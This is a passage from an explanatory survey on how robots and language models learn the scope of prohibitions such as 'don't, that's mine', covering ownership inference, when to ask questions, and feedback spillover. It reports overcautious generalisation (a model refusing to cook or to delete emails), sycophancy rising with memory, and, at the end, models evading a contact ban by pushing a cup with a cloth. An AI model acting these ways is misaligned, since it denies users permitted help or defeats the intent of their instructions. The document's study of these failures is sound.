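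In the third scene, the robot already knows who owns each block. It hears that there are three blocks it must not pick up, all owned, and a fourth it may pick up, which has no owner. From these four examples it infers the wider rule that it shouldn't pick up anything that belongs to someone, and it refuses when asked to pick up another of Xuan's blocks.

The measured results therefore concern induction from several examples. The smallest set in the simulations covered five blocks. The system generalised from a single reprimand only in a demonstration, which used one scene and had two of the system's creators as the users. The demonstration shows that a robot can do this, but not how often it would get the scope right with other people, objects or wordings.

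### Later robots that learn who owns what

Most later work has focused on the third store, the record of who owns what. *An Interactive Learning Framework for Item Ownership Relationship in Service Robots* (2023) describes a design for a robot that learns who owns an item by watching people handle it, or from a user who holds it up to show that it is theirs. The paper leaves evaluation of the design to future work.

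A robot can't always tell who owns an object by watching who handles it, because people borrow things. Hashimoto and colleagues tested their system, COIN, on this problem with 34 objects in a simulated home shared by a father, a mother and a son. COIN gives a language model each person's role and occupation, a summary of who has used the object and how, and information about nearby and similar-looking objects. The model scores each person as a possible owner, and the robot asks a question when the scores don't clearly identify one.

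They compared COIN with two simple rules, one that picks the most recent user as the owner and one that picks the most frequent user. The figures are the shares of objects for which each method identified exactly the right owner or owners.

| How people used the objects | Most recent user | Most frequent user | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the owner used them | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| others sometimes borrowed them | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
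| several owners shared them | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| all objects | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Hashimoto and colleagues describe the "most recent user" rule as in the style of Tan and colleagues. But Tan and colleagues' system also uses position, colour and people's own claims, and can represent joint owners, so these figures don't show how well it would have done.

COIN's near-perfect result also depends heavily on asking questions, an average of 28.4 for 34 objects. Without questions, its score fell to 0.574, slightly below that of the rule that names the last person to use the object. ActOwL, an earlier system from the same line of work that chooses questions by the expected information in their answers, asked 19.7 questions and scored 0.674.

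This is weak evidence that language models can work out owners for themselves, but it comes from an old model. COIN used GPT-4o, which passed 24% of the episodes on the household benchmark by Kim and colleagues, while GPT-6 Astra passed 84%. A current model might need to ask far less, but nobody seems to have repeated the ownership test with one.

COOL (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a system for the four-legged robot Spot, infers ownership without asking questions. The robot roams an office, recognises the same people and objects over time, and records who does what with which object. When someone asks for "Simba's backpack", a language model reads these records and decides whether each candidate belongs to a particular person, is shared, or has an unknown owner. It treats drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and repeated use as stronger evidence than a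 single use.

The robot also chooses where to watch. It stays in a room while it expects activity there, then moves to places where things often change or where its records are old.

Huber and colleagues tested the system in three settings:

- On a synthetic record of a day in an office, with perfect information about what had happened, it answered every ownership question correctly. Without the records of how people used things, it answered a third of them.
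- On three hours of sitcom footage, where it had to recognise people and objects itself, it answered about 84% of 30 ownership questions. This fell to 50% when the researchers introduced identity swaps at a rate of 50%.
- In a real office, it reached the right object in 37 of 40 runs that depended on knowing the owner.

The sitcom result is probably the most informative about ownership, because the characters pass objects around. The office had few people and objects, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that borrowed or briefly handled objects remain difficult. If Ben drinks from Ana's mug every morning, a robot that relies on use alone has good reason to think the mug is Ben's.

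EgoAsk, a system by Hu and colleagues, lets the owner teach a household robot. The robot receives the view from the user's smart glasses and asks about an object while the user is handling it. A language model chooses the questions by going through tasks the robot might later do with the object and working out what personal information would change the robot's decision. For a cup, that could be who owns it, what they drink from it, and whether other people may use it.

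The last of these is closer to a norm than anything in COIN or COOL, because it concerns what is allowed as well as who owns the cup. But the robot learns it by asking about the individual cup. Hu and colleagues studied how burdensome the teaching felt to 18 people. Participants found it easier to keep track of what the robot still had to learn when the robot asked the questions, although their overall workload didn't differ significantly.

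### Owners without rules

None of these newer systems infers a rule from a prohibition. COOL uses ownership to find things, COIN to interpret phrases such as "my cup", and EgoAsk to choose suitable objects for later requests. With any of them, Ana's robot could learn that the blue pen is hers, but not that it should therefore leave the pen on the table.

Current models seem able to apply a household rule once they have it. To check whether models were following the rules they were given or relying on familiar customs, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes set during a Korean family's New Year, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. Of the 57 attempts across seven models that had succeeded under the original rules, 56 also succeeded under the reversed ones. This is encouraging for a robot that stores an unusual rule such as "only Ana minds", though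 in these episodes somebody had already stated the rule and its scope.

A designer might therefore combine a newer method of finding owners, such as COIN, with Tan and colleagues' store of norms, but COIN's scores couldn't be used directly. Tan and colleagues' system needs the probability that Ana owns the pen. COIN's scores are a language model's rough confidence, and Hashimoto and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities. If COIN gives Ana a score of 0.75, that doesn't mean the rule "Ana's things" has a 75% chance of covering the pen.

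COIN deals with this by using conformal prediction to turn the scores into a set of plausible owners. It checks the model's scores against objects whose owners are known, then sets the cut-off so that the set should include the true owner at least 80% of the time. For shared objects, the guarantee is weaker than Hashimoto and colleagues state. They calibrate the cut-off on whichever true owner has the highest score, so the guarantee is only that the set includes at least one of the owners. If Ana and Ben share a teapot, the set might contain only Ana, and a robot that accepts her permission to throw it away would do so without asking Ben.

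## Acting, asking and revising while the rule is uncertain

Even with a perfect record of who owns what, Ana's robot would put the probability that Ben's plate is off limits at 0.22. It can throw the plate away, leave it on the table, or ask somebody.

### What each choice costs

Suppose that throwing away a forbidden object costs 20, leaving an object that could have gone costs 1, and asking a question costs 0.3. These costs are invented, like the probabilities. If an object is off limits with probability p, the expected costs are:

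- 20p for throwing it away
- 1 − p for leaving it
- 0.3 for asking, provided the answer is right

The table uses the probabilities from the size principle and rounds only at the end.

| Object | Probability that it is off limits | Throw away | Leave | Ask | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's blue pen | 0.86 | 17.2 | 0.14 | 0.3 | leave |
| Ben's white plate | 0.22 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 0.3 | ask |
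| unowned red can | 0.013 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.3 | throw away |

If nobody is around to answer, the robot should throw an object away only when 20p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 1/21, or about 0.048. It should therefore leave an object even when there is a 94% chance that nobody would mind. If it can ask, it should throw the object away when p is below 0.3 ÷ 20 = 0.015, leave it when p is above 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and ask in between. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation, in which the expected utility of each option is a straight line in p and the best choice changes only where two lines cross.

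A question is worth at most what the robot expects to lose by choosing without an answer. That loss is 0.78 for the plate, 0.26 for the can and 0.14 for the pen, so only the question about the plate is worth asking. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) call this loss expected regret in *Act or Clarify?* and use it to model when people ask questions. In one of their experiments, 118 people imagined hearing a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask which cabinet.

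Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher when a request was ambiguous than when it wasn't, but adding a third possibility didn't raise them further. They rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. So people seem to ask about most real ambiguities, however serious a mistake would be. A robot that decides whether to ask by weighing the consequences of a mistake would ask less often than people do when mistakes are minor.

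### When the costs change

A designer has to guess the costs, and different guesses lead to different choices.

| Cost of throwing away a forbidden object | Cost of a question | Ana's pen | Ben's plate | Red can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | leave | ask | throw away |
| 20 | 0.1 | ask | ask | ask |
| 20 | 0.8 | leave | leave | throw away |
| 1 | 0.3 | leave | throw away | throw away |
| 200 | 0.3 | leave | ask | ask |

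If the penalty for asking a question is more than 20/21, or about 0.95, the robot should never ask, because at least one of leaving the object and throwing it away always has a lower expected penalty.

The choice about the can is close even with the original loss values. If every fitting rule is given the same likelihood, the probability that the prohibition covers the can rises from 0.013 to 0.015. Throwing it away then has an expected loss of 0.303, so the robot should ask, though asking is only slightly better.

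The choice about Ben's plate is much more stable. Different priors and sampling assumptions gave six probabilities between 0.05 and 0.83, and the robot should ask for all of them except 0.83. This is a strong argument for letting the robot ask, because Ben's answer then replaces the designer's guess about what households are like.

### Things nobody can replace

The calculation so far treats losing any forbidden object as equally bad, but Ana can buy another pen and can't buy another copy of an old photograph. If losing the photograph counts as a loss of 1,000, the robot should throw it away without asking only if the probability that it is off limits is below 0.0003, and one order can't make a robot that certain.

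The robot may also fail to recognise an irreplaceable object, and even a small chance of a very large loss can change what it should do with apparent rubbish. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for one object in a hundred and 20 for the rest. The average loss is then 29.8, so the expected loss from throwing away the can rises from 0.26 to 0.38, and the robot should ask about it.

A designer can also make the action easier to undo. If the robot puts things in a box by the door for a week before it bins them, the penalty for a mistake might be 2, because Ben only has to take his plate back. With nobody around to ask, the robot should then box any object with less than a 1/3 probability of being off limits, including the plate. Without the box, it would have to leave the plate where it is.

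Waiting isn't always safe, though. Pathak and Krishna point out in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) that a question delays the task and may affect whether the robot can still recover. A robot holding a full cup tilted over a laptop should put the cup upright before it asks anything.

### Robots that ask

Much of the recent work on robots that ask for help builds on KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model suggests four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction, which COIN later used for owners, sets a cut-off, and the robot asks a person if more than one option is above it.

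In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials, against 81% for a simpler method that chose the right plan equally often. In another test, a robot arm had only partial information about the preferences of the person it was sorting food for. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it needed help at least once in 92% of them.

KnowNo guarantees how often the robot succeeds without accounting for how serious its failures are. Suppose the cut-off keeps every option with a probability of at least 5%. The robot would ask about Ana's pen, even though leaving it would cause less trouble than asking, and would throw away the red can. It would also throw away a photograph that was just as unlikely to be off limits as the can.

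In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) later wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with an ambiguous and a clear version. KnowNo and two similar methods struggled to tell when to ask, although the language models in that test are now old. The researchers also distinguish ambiguities that a robot should always ask about, such as which of two mugs someone prefers, from ones that common sense usually settles, such as whether to wash vegetables for a salad. Whether Ben wants to keep his plate is a matter of preference, like the choice of mug, so the robot should ask him.

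Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, let a robot arm choose between acting, asking a question and requesting that a person steer it by hand. An ambiguous instruction might be "move the cup to a bin" when there was one bin for clean cups and one for dirty ones. On such instructions, asking raised the success rate by 15 percentage points (three more successes in 20 trials) over a similar system that relied on its first judgement.

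In the cup task, people had to intervene for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever its control models disagreed. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step, so these figures are a poor measure of how tiresome the questions were.

Pathak and Krishna tested whether models take into account the penalty for asking a question. In their simulation, a robot that has failed, by dropping an object for example, can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one carries 10 more, and a question carries 3. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With these values, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. The threshold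 rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. If it is 10, the robot should never ask.

None of the six open models Pathak and Krishna tested changed how often it asked when the cost of a question changed, and three asked every time. Before asking, the four models with enough data diagnosed failures no better than someone who always guesses the most common cause, but a single answer raised their accuracy to between 70 and 81%. Pathak and Krishna conclude that a designer should calculate when to ask from measured accuracy and stated costs instead of relying on the model's confidence. The largest model had only 16 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may do better, but a designer still loses nothing by doing this calculation outside the model.

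### When the answer is wrong

Asking can fail because the person misunderstands the question or the robot misunderstands the answer. In Pathak and Krishna's test, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% when the simulated person described the problem in everyday words ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers") instead of naming one of the listed causes. Ben might well answer "Oh, that old thing?" and expect the robot to know what he means.

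For Ben's plate, suppose the robot gets the wrong answer 5% of the time. A wrong answer makes it throw the plate away if the plate is off limits, for a penalty of 20, or leave it if it isn't, for a penalty of 1. The expected penalty for asking is then 0.3 + 0.05 × (20 × 0.22 + 0.78), or about 0.56, which is still less than the 0.78 for leaving the plate. At a 10% error rate, the expected penalty for asking rises to 0.81, so the robot should leave the plate.

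The wording of the question matters. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, argue that questions chosen only for how much information they would provide can be hard to answer, which leads to wrong or uncertain answers and further questions. Their robot looks for features, such as colour or shape, that are informative and easy to answer questions about. "Ben, may I throw this plate away?" is easier to answer than "Does the rule about Ana's possessions extend to yours?", though the answer gives the robot less information.

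### How many questions people will put up with

Ben and Cem own ten of the objects on the table. Asking about each one separately would carry a total penalty of 3, and probably more, because the tenth question is more annoying than the first. Asking once whether the rule covers everybody's things carries a penalty of 0.3 if people can answer reliably.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues limited how many questions software agents could ask, testing eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Each question counted as 1 unit of the user's attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if avoidable. Limits of one to three questions reduced the attention used by 36 to 73%, and the agents kept 86 to 94% of the task reward they earned without a limit. Adding a step that checked each question against a memory of the user's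 earlier answers reduced the attention used by a further 13%, with little loss of reward.

Once an agent reached its limit on questions, it had to continue without asking. A shopping assistant that guesses wrong may get the wrong size of shirt. Ana's robot should treat running out of questions as a reason to leave Ben's plate, because the loss is 0.78 for leaving it and 4.3 for throwing it away.

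If the robot has only one question left, it should ask about the object for which a question saves the most, which may not be the object it is least sure of. The blue notebook that may be Ana's, Ben's or nobody's is off limits with probability 0.5, so leaving it has an expected loss of 0.5, and a question saves 0.2. A question about Ben's plate saves 0.48, even though the robot is more certain about the plate. It is fairly certain that the plate could be removed, but without an answer it would have to leave it.

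Before asking anyone, the robot can also look for an answer itself, for instance by checking its records of who uses what. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many searches should fail before an agent asks. In its example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. When the penalty is low, the agent should ask first and keep searching while it waits.

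### Exception or counterexample

Suppose the robot asks about Ben's plate and someone says the plate can be taken away. What the robot should learn depends on who said so and why.

If Ana, Ben and Cem have agreed on the house rules and tell the robot that the rule never covered the plate, their answer is a counterexample. "Anyone's things" and "anything" both cover the plate, so both drop to zero. The remaining four rules share the probability:

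| Do not throw away... | Before the answer | After a counterexample | After Ben's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| this mug | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| mugs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| red things | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ana's things | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| anyone's things | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| anything | 0.003 | 0 | 0.003 |

If Ben gives permission as the owner, he is using his right to decide, and the probabilities in the last column don't change. This requires rules with an exception for consent, such as "Don't throw away anyone's things without their consent." Ben's permission is consistent with that rule. Without the exception, the robot would have to give up the wide rule the first time an owner agreed to part with something.

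Mistaking consent for a counterexample is the more dangerous error. The robot would then throw away, without asking, the seven other things of Ben's and Cem's that aren't mugs, for a loss of 140 if they were protected. If it mistakes a counterexample for consent, it asks at most nine unnecessary questions, for a loss of at most 2.7. So when an owner gives permission for his own object, the robot should treat it as consent unless he says otherwise.

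The robot can also remain undecided. If it thinks Ben's words are half as likely under the two wide rules as under the others, the probability that his other things are off limits falls from 0.22 to 0.12, and it should ask about the next one. If Ben offers permission before anyone asks, his offer may even support the wide rule, since people don't usually give permission they think nobody needs.

To revise its interpretation later, the robot needs a record of what people said. Zhang and colleagues tested a memory that stores each user's replies word for word, separately from a summary that the model may revise. A household robot could store "Ben said the plate could go" separately from its interpretation that Ben doesn't mind losing things. If Ben then protests about his pen, the robot can correct the interpretation without losing the record that he gave permission for the plate.

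### New owners and bans that expire

The facts can change while the rule stays the same. If Ana gives her red mug to Ben, it no longer falls under "Ana's things", but it is still a mug, still red and still somebody's. The probability that it is off limits falls from 1 to 0.36, and the robot should ask Ben before throwing it away. This assumes that the rule "this mug" still applies after the gift, which is doubtful because Ana's reason was that the mug was hers.

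An order can also expire without anybody saying so. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that Ana's order was only for today. The probability that her pen is off limits tomorrow is then 0.86 × 0.7, or about 0.60. The expected loss from leaving the pen is now 0.40, so the robot should ask about it tomorrow, even if it was right to leave it without asking today. If Ana says the order was permanent, the robot can store that and needn't ask again.

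The robot should not start from scratch when circumstances change. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people over a series of tasks, found that one method often kept asking many questions, especially when the scene or the person changed. When a visitor arrives, Ana's robot may need to learn which coat belongs to whom, but it can still use what it knows about her mug.

### Why rules that are too broad last

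A robot is more likely to discover that its rule is too narrow than that it is too broad. If Ana meant all her things but the robot learned to leave only her mug alone, it will soon reach for her pen, and she will stop it again. A robot that learned to leave everyone's things alone, when only Ana minds, will leave Ben's old newspaper on the table. Ben may not notice, or may bin it himself. Because the robot never tries to clear the newspaper away, it doesn't learn that Ben wouldn't have objected.

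Suppose people correct the robot for 90% of the objects it wrongly throws away but only 10% of those it wrongly leaves. On average, the first correction comes with about the 1.1th wrongly discarded object or the 10th wrongly left one. Since each wrongly discarded object does 20 units of harm and each wrongly left one does 1, the robot has by then done about 22 units of harm in the first case and 10 in the second. Leaving too much is therefore still the better mistake under these assumptions. But if people correct only one wrongly left object in 50, the harm from leaving too much rises to 50 units, and the overly broad rule becomes the more harmful one even though each mistake is minor.

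Tan and colleagues' simulation didn't have this problem, because the teacher also corrected the robot whenever it wrongly failed to act. They say this standardises how human instructors usually give guidance, which seems optimistic. Someone who comes back to a half-cleared table might complain that it isn't finished, but "you missed some" doesn't tell the robot which of the fifteen objects it should have cleared.

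With a less attentive teacher, their system could reinforce its own mistakes, because it treats uncorrected predictions as true examples. It would record every newspaper it wrongly left alone as a forbidden object, which would make the rule behind the mistake look better supported.

Calculating the loss for each decision separately has a related weakness. Leaving Ana's pen has a loss of 0.14 and asking a question has a loss of 0.3, so the robot leaves the pen each time and never finds out whether it could have cleared it away. Over three rounds of clearing, the loss from leaving the pen adds up to 0.41, which is more than the loss from asking once. If the robot expects at least three rounds and the answer will stay valid, it should ask at the start.

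### Getting the missing corrections

The most direct remedy is for the robot to ask about an object it would otherwise leave alone. It should sometimes ask even when it is fairly confident, particularly if a rule makes it repeatedly leave many objects alone.

Reporting what it left undone takes less of people's attention than asking about each object. After clearing the table, the robot might say, "I left the newspaper and the plate because I think they're Ben's." It should give the reason because a wrong belief about the owner and a rule that is too broad need different corrections. Ben can reply "the newspaper isn't mine" in the first case, or "you can always throw out my old papers" in the second.

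The user study of EgoAsk offers some support for asking questions after a task. Hu and colleagues also tested a robot that waited until the task was over, and its questions, like EgoAsk's, left people less worried about omissions than when they had to lead the teaching. Eleven participants ranked EgoAsk first, five ranked questions after the task first, and two ranked user-led teaching first. But they were teaching the robot facts about objects, so the study doesn't show that they would notice a rule that was too broad.

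A periodic review can catch what the reports miss, including orders that have expired. Once a month, the robot could read out each rule and name a few objects it has kept because of that rule: "I don't throw away anything that belongs to any of you, so I've kept Ben's newspapers since June. Is that right?" The examples matter because Ben may agree with the rule as stated and object only when he hears about the newspapers.

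The robot shouldn't count silence as agreement in either case, because people skip reports just as they overlook a newspaper left on a table. If Ben hasn't replied, the robot still doesn't know whether he agrees.

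## When a language model receives the order

A robot can read out its rules for review only if it stores them as rules. If Ana's robot instead uses a language model to decide what to do, her "Don't, that's mine" can affect its behaviour in two ways. Her words can stay in the text the model reads, either in the conversation or as a saved note. Or somebody can train the model on them, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

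The choice affects how long the order lasts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for learning from verbal feedback by when the feedback takes effect. Feedback that arrives while the model is working corrects only that episode, unless the agent saves it to memory. Feedback that becomes training data affects every later interaction.

Neither way produces a rule that a person can read and correct, like Tan and colleagues' `forbid trash if ownedBy any`. The text contains Ana's words but doesn't list what they cover, and the weights don't contain even her words in a readable form. A designer can ask the model which rule it is following, but its answer may not match what it does. To find the rule's scope, the designer has to present many objects and see which ones the model leaves alone.

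### How far one remark spreads

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, made an early and detailed measurement of this kind. They used 100 pieces of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They wrote half themselves, had GPT-4 write the other half, and made sure that every piece applied only in some contexts. They then tested Mistral-7B, a small model that is now old, on three kinds of prompt. One piece of feedback asked for code without explanations in answer to specific Python coding questions:

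| Kind of prompt | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| in scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | yes |
| near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | no |
| out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | no |

Near-scope prompts are the hard ones because they resemble the prompts the feedback is about. If Ana meant only her own things, Ben's plate is a near-scope case.

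Stephan and colleagues' own method, C3PO, turns one piece of feedback into training data:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request the feedback might concern, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection.
2. The model answers all the prompts as it normally would.
3. For the in-scope prompts only, the model revises its answers to follow the feedback.

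Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L<sub>DPO</sub>(in scope) + λ<sub>1</sub> L<sub>SFT</sub>(out of scope) + λ<sub>2</sub> L<sub>SFT</sub>(near scope)

The first term teaches the new behaviour. For a prompt x with revised answer y<sup>+</sup> and original answer y<sup>−</sup>, it is

L<sub>DPO</sub> = −log σ( log [π(y<sup>+</sup>|x) ÷ π<sub>0</sub>(y<sup>+</sup>|x)] − log [π(y<sup>−</sup>|x) ÷ π<sub>0</sub>(y<sup>−</sup>|x)] )

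averaged over all such pairs. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Before training, both ratios are 1, so the term equals −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original one, σ rises to 0.8 and the term falls to 0.22.

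The other two terms preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Each is −log π(y|x), where y is the original model's answer to a prompt x that the feedback doesn't concern, so it grows if training makes that answer less likely. The out-of-scope term protects unrelated behaviour, and the near-scope term teaches the model where the feedback stops applying. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set how much each term counts.

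C3PO therefore needs the scope to be set before training starts, and it uses GPT-4 to set it. This works well enough when the user specifies where the feedback applies, such as in emails to one's boss. But it's unclear from Ana's "that's mine" whether Ben's plate is in scope or near scope. If GPT-4 classes the plate as near scope, training teaches the robot's model to keep throwing it away.

### Adherence against spillover

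Stephan and colleagues scored each new answer against the original model's answer to the same prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Adherence* is the average score on in-scope prompts. *Unwanted change* is the average size of the change, in either direction, on the other prompts. The combined score is the average of adherence and (1 − unwanted change).

| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change | Combined |
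|---|---|---|---|
| feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| training on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| the same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| the first term of C3PO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

The model followed the feedback best when it was in the prompt, but also applied it widely where it didn't belong, even though the prompt told it to be selective. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback applied halved the unwanted change, but also reduced adherence by about 40%. C3PO cut the unwanted change by 70% and reduced adherence by only 17%.

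A model that repeated its original answers would score 0 in the first two columns and 0.50 overall. So by this measure, prompting was only slightly better than doing nothing, and the first term of C3PO alone was worse.

The combined score treats both errors as equally bad, which would be wrong for Ana's table, where the penalty is 20 for failing to apply a ban and 1 for applying it needlessly. If we treat the scores as rates, which they are only roughly, and assume equally many cases of each kind, the total penalty is 20 × 0.323 + 0.503, or about 7.0, for prompting and about 8.9 for C3PO. Prompting therefore does better here, although it spreads the ban more widely.

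Stephan and colleagues also tried to confine feedback with a stricter constraint, which made the model match the original model's probabilities at every step of an answer, but this substantially reduced adherence. In another test, they trained the model on two pieces of feedback separately and then combined the resulting changes to its weights. Across 10 such pairs, combining the changes hardly affected the scores. This is promising for a household that adds rules one at a time, although it would soon have more rules than the two combined here.

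GPT-4 wrote the prompts and graded most of the answers, so its idea of where feedback applies shaped both the training and the test. The exact figures are weak evidence about current models. Newer studies have tested current assistants and agents, but with other tasks and scores, so they can't show how much of the 0.503 a stronger model would avoid.

### Training on a narrow rule

When Stephan and colleagues trained with only the first term, the unwanted change was larger than the adherence. This is partly because unwanted change counts shifts in both directions, but the result still shows that training on a narrow set of examples can alter answers far outside it.

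*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes the broader claim that training Claude to show even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. Anthropic worries that a model trained this way might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to.

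Ana's robot could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its designer trains the model never to throw away anything with an owner, even when the owner asks. The model might learn only that rule, or it might also learn that avoiding blame matters more than being useful, and then refuse to cook because somebody could dislike the meal. A designer who tested it only on the 20 objects would see that the robot was too cautious about property, but not that it had become too cautious about other tasks as well.

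The claim is plausible, and Anthropic has experience training such models. But the company calls it its present understanding and cites no experiment for it in the passage. The *RLVF* scores don't test the claim either, because they measure whether the requested behaviour spread (for instance, whether emojis also disappeared from emails to friends), not whether the model's character changed.

Anthropic responds by explaining most rules to the model. In its announcement of the document, Anthropic argues that to handle new situations, models need to know why it wants them to behave in certain ways. It keeps fixed rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviours, because these make a model more predictable and easier to test.

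The constitution also covers bans given without a reason. An airline might tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss current weather, even if customers ask. A new employee would probably assume that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays, and Anthropic wants Claude to reason in the same way and tell customers that it can't discuss the subject. Inferring the airline's reason resembles supplying the missing premise behind "that's mine". Anthropic wants Claude to give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do, so the same approach would let a model question an order to throw things away more readily than an order to leave them alone.

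### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

An assistant that saves notes about its user doesn't need retraining, but it has to decide when each note applies. The coding agents that Liang and colleagues tested usually wrote notes that were broader than the remarks they were based on. Even a correctly worded note can do damage if the model applies it to the wrong task.

*PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge this kind of mistake, includes an example close to Ana's case. While planning a concert, a user says that they see only original artists and refuse tribute acts. Later they ask for help choosing a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, and the assistant recommends "the original Osteria Barolo", citing the rule about concerts. In another example, a user with severe social anxiety needs private sessions and would prefer a female practitioner "if possible".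 The mistake is to make this mild preference the main criterion in an urgent search for a dermatologist.

Sometimes a single word seems to cause the error. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a user who nearly drowned while diving and now fears deep water. When the user asked about documentaries on deep-sea exploration, models warned about the phobia instead of recommending films. According to the paper, the word "deep" linked the request to the note about the user's fear.

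Better search would remove some of these mistakes but probably not all. In tests reported in *OP-Bench* (2026), systems retrieved notes even when they were completely irrelevant, and models then gave the notes more attention than the user's question, even after a correction for length. "Attention" here measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, but it is only indirect evidence of what caused an answer. A relevant note can also be out of place, as in the *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery.

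Two studies measured what saving a note changes, though both concern users' beliefs and not their prohibitions:

- In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the failure rate on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5 to 44.9% with it. Memory also made agents choose worse settings when they used software tools.
- In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents that had accepted a user's claim in one domain then worked on tasks in another. They failed in 43.4% of cases if they had saved the claim and in 17.8% if it had stayed in the first chat.

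Similarly, an assistant with a note that reads "Ana doesn't want her things thrown away" might refuse when she asks it to delete her old emails, or ask her to confirm every message. If the note also recorded the circumstances ("said when the robot was about to bin her red mug"), the assistant would be more likely to recognise that her order wasn't about emails.

### Bans that fade during long tasks

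The model that moves a robot's arm may fail to process a ban at all. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested robot controllers on instructions with an exclusion, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". To succeed, the robot had to finish the task and respect the exclusion. π0.5, a widely used controller, succeeded in 2.60% of simulated trials. Extra training raised its success rate to 88.45% in simulation, and from 12.4% to 88.8% on a real robot.

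The extra training paired each exclusion with ordinary instructions that satisfied it (pick up the hamburger, pick up the fries) and one that broke it (pick up the chips), so Li and colleagues had already worked out which objects each exclusion covered. In all these tests the exclusion was part of the current instruction, so the robot didn't have to remember it from an earlier task. A designer could avoid the weakness by having a language model choose the objects and send the arm only positive commands, such as "pick up the can".

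The language model must then keep following Ana's order, perhaps for hours. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a simulated software fault to investigate, along with eight rules about how to write their answers. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and the other five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Formatting rules are trivial, but a program can check exactly whether a model follows them.

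Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn of the conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, but the model included the required incident number every time. Compliance with prohibitions fell faster than compliance with requirements in three of the four models for which Gamage had data on each rule. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed both kinds of rule almost perfectly.

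In Gamage's study, failures increased with the amount of text, and the number of turns had no clear effect of its own. Some runs included added descriptions of 20 software tools, about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) in all. Repeating the rules restored compliance if it had not already dropped too far, so the robot could repeat Ana's order to the model before each new task.

Gamage argues that bans on disclosing passwords or private data have the same structure and should fade in the same way, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether they fade at the same rate. A model might follow a ban on throwing away somebody's photograph more reliably than one on bullet points, because it has other reasons to respect the first.

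*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's account of a model it built to work for very long periods, reports a similar weakness. The company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them helped it stay within bounds for longer.

### The same result by another route

A model can also remember a ban but apply it only to the action it names. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark of whether models that plan for robots decline tasks they should. It lists 137 responses in which a model tried to get round a ban on contact by using another object. In one, the model proposed pushing a cup with a cloth instead of touching it.

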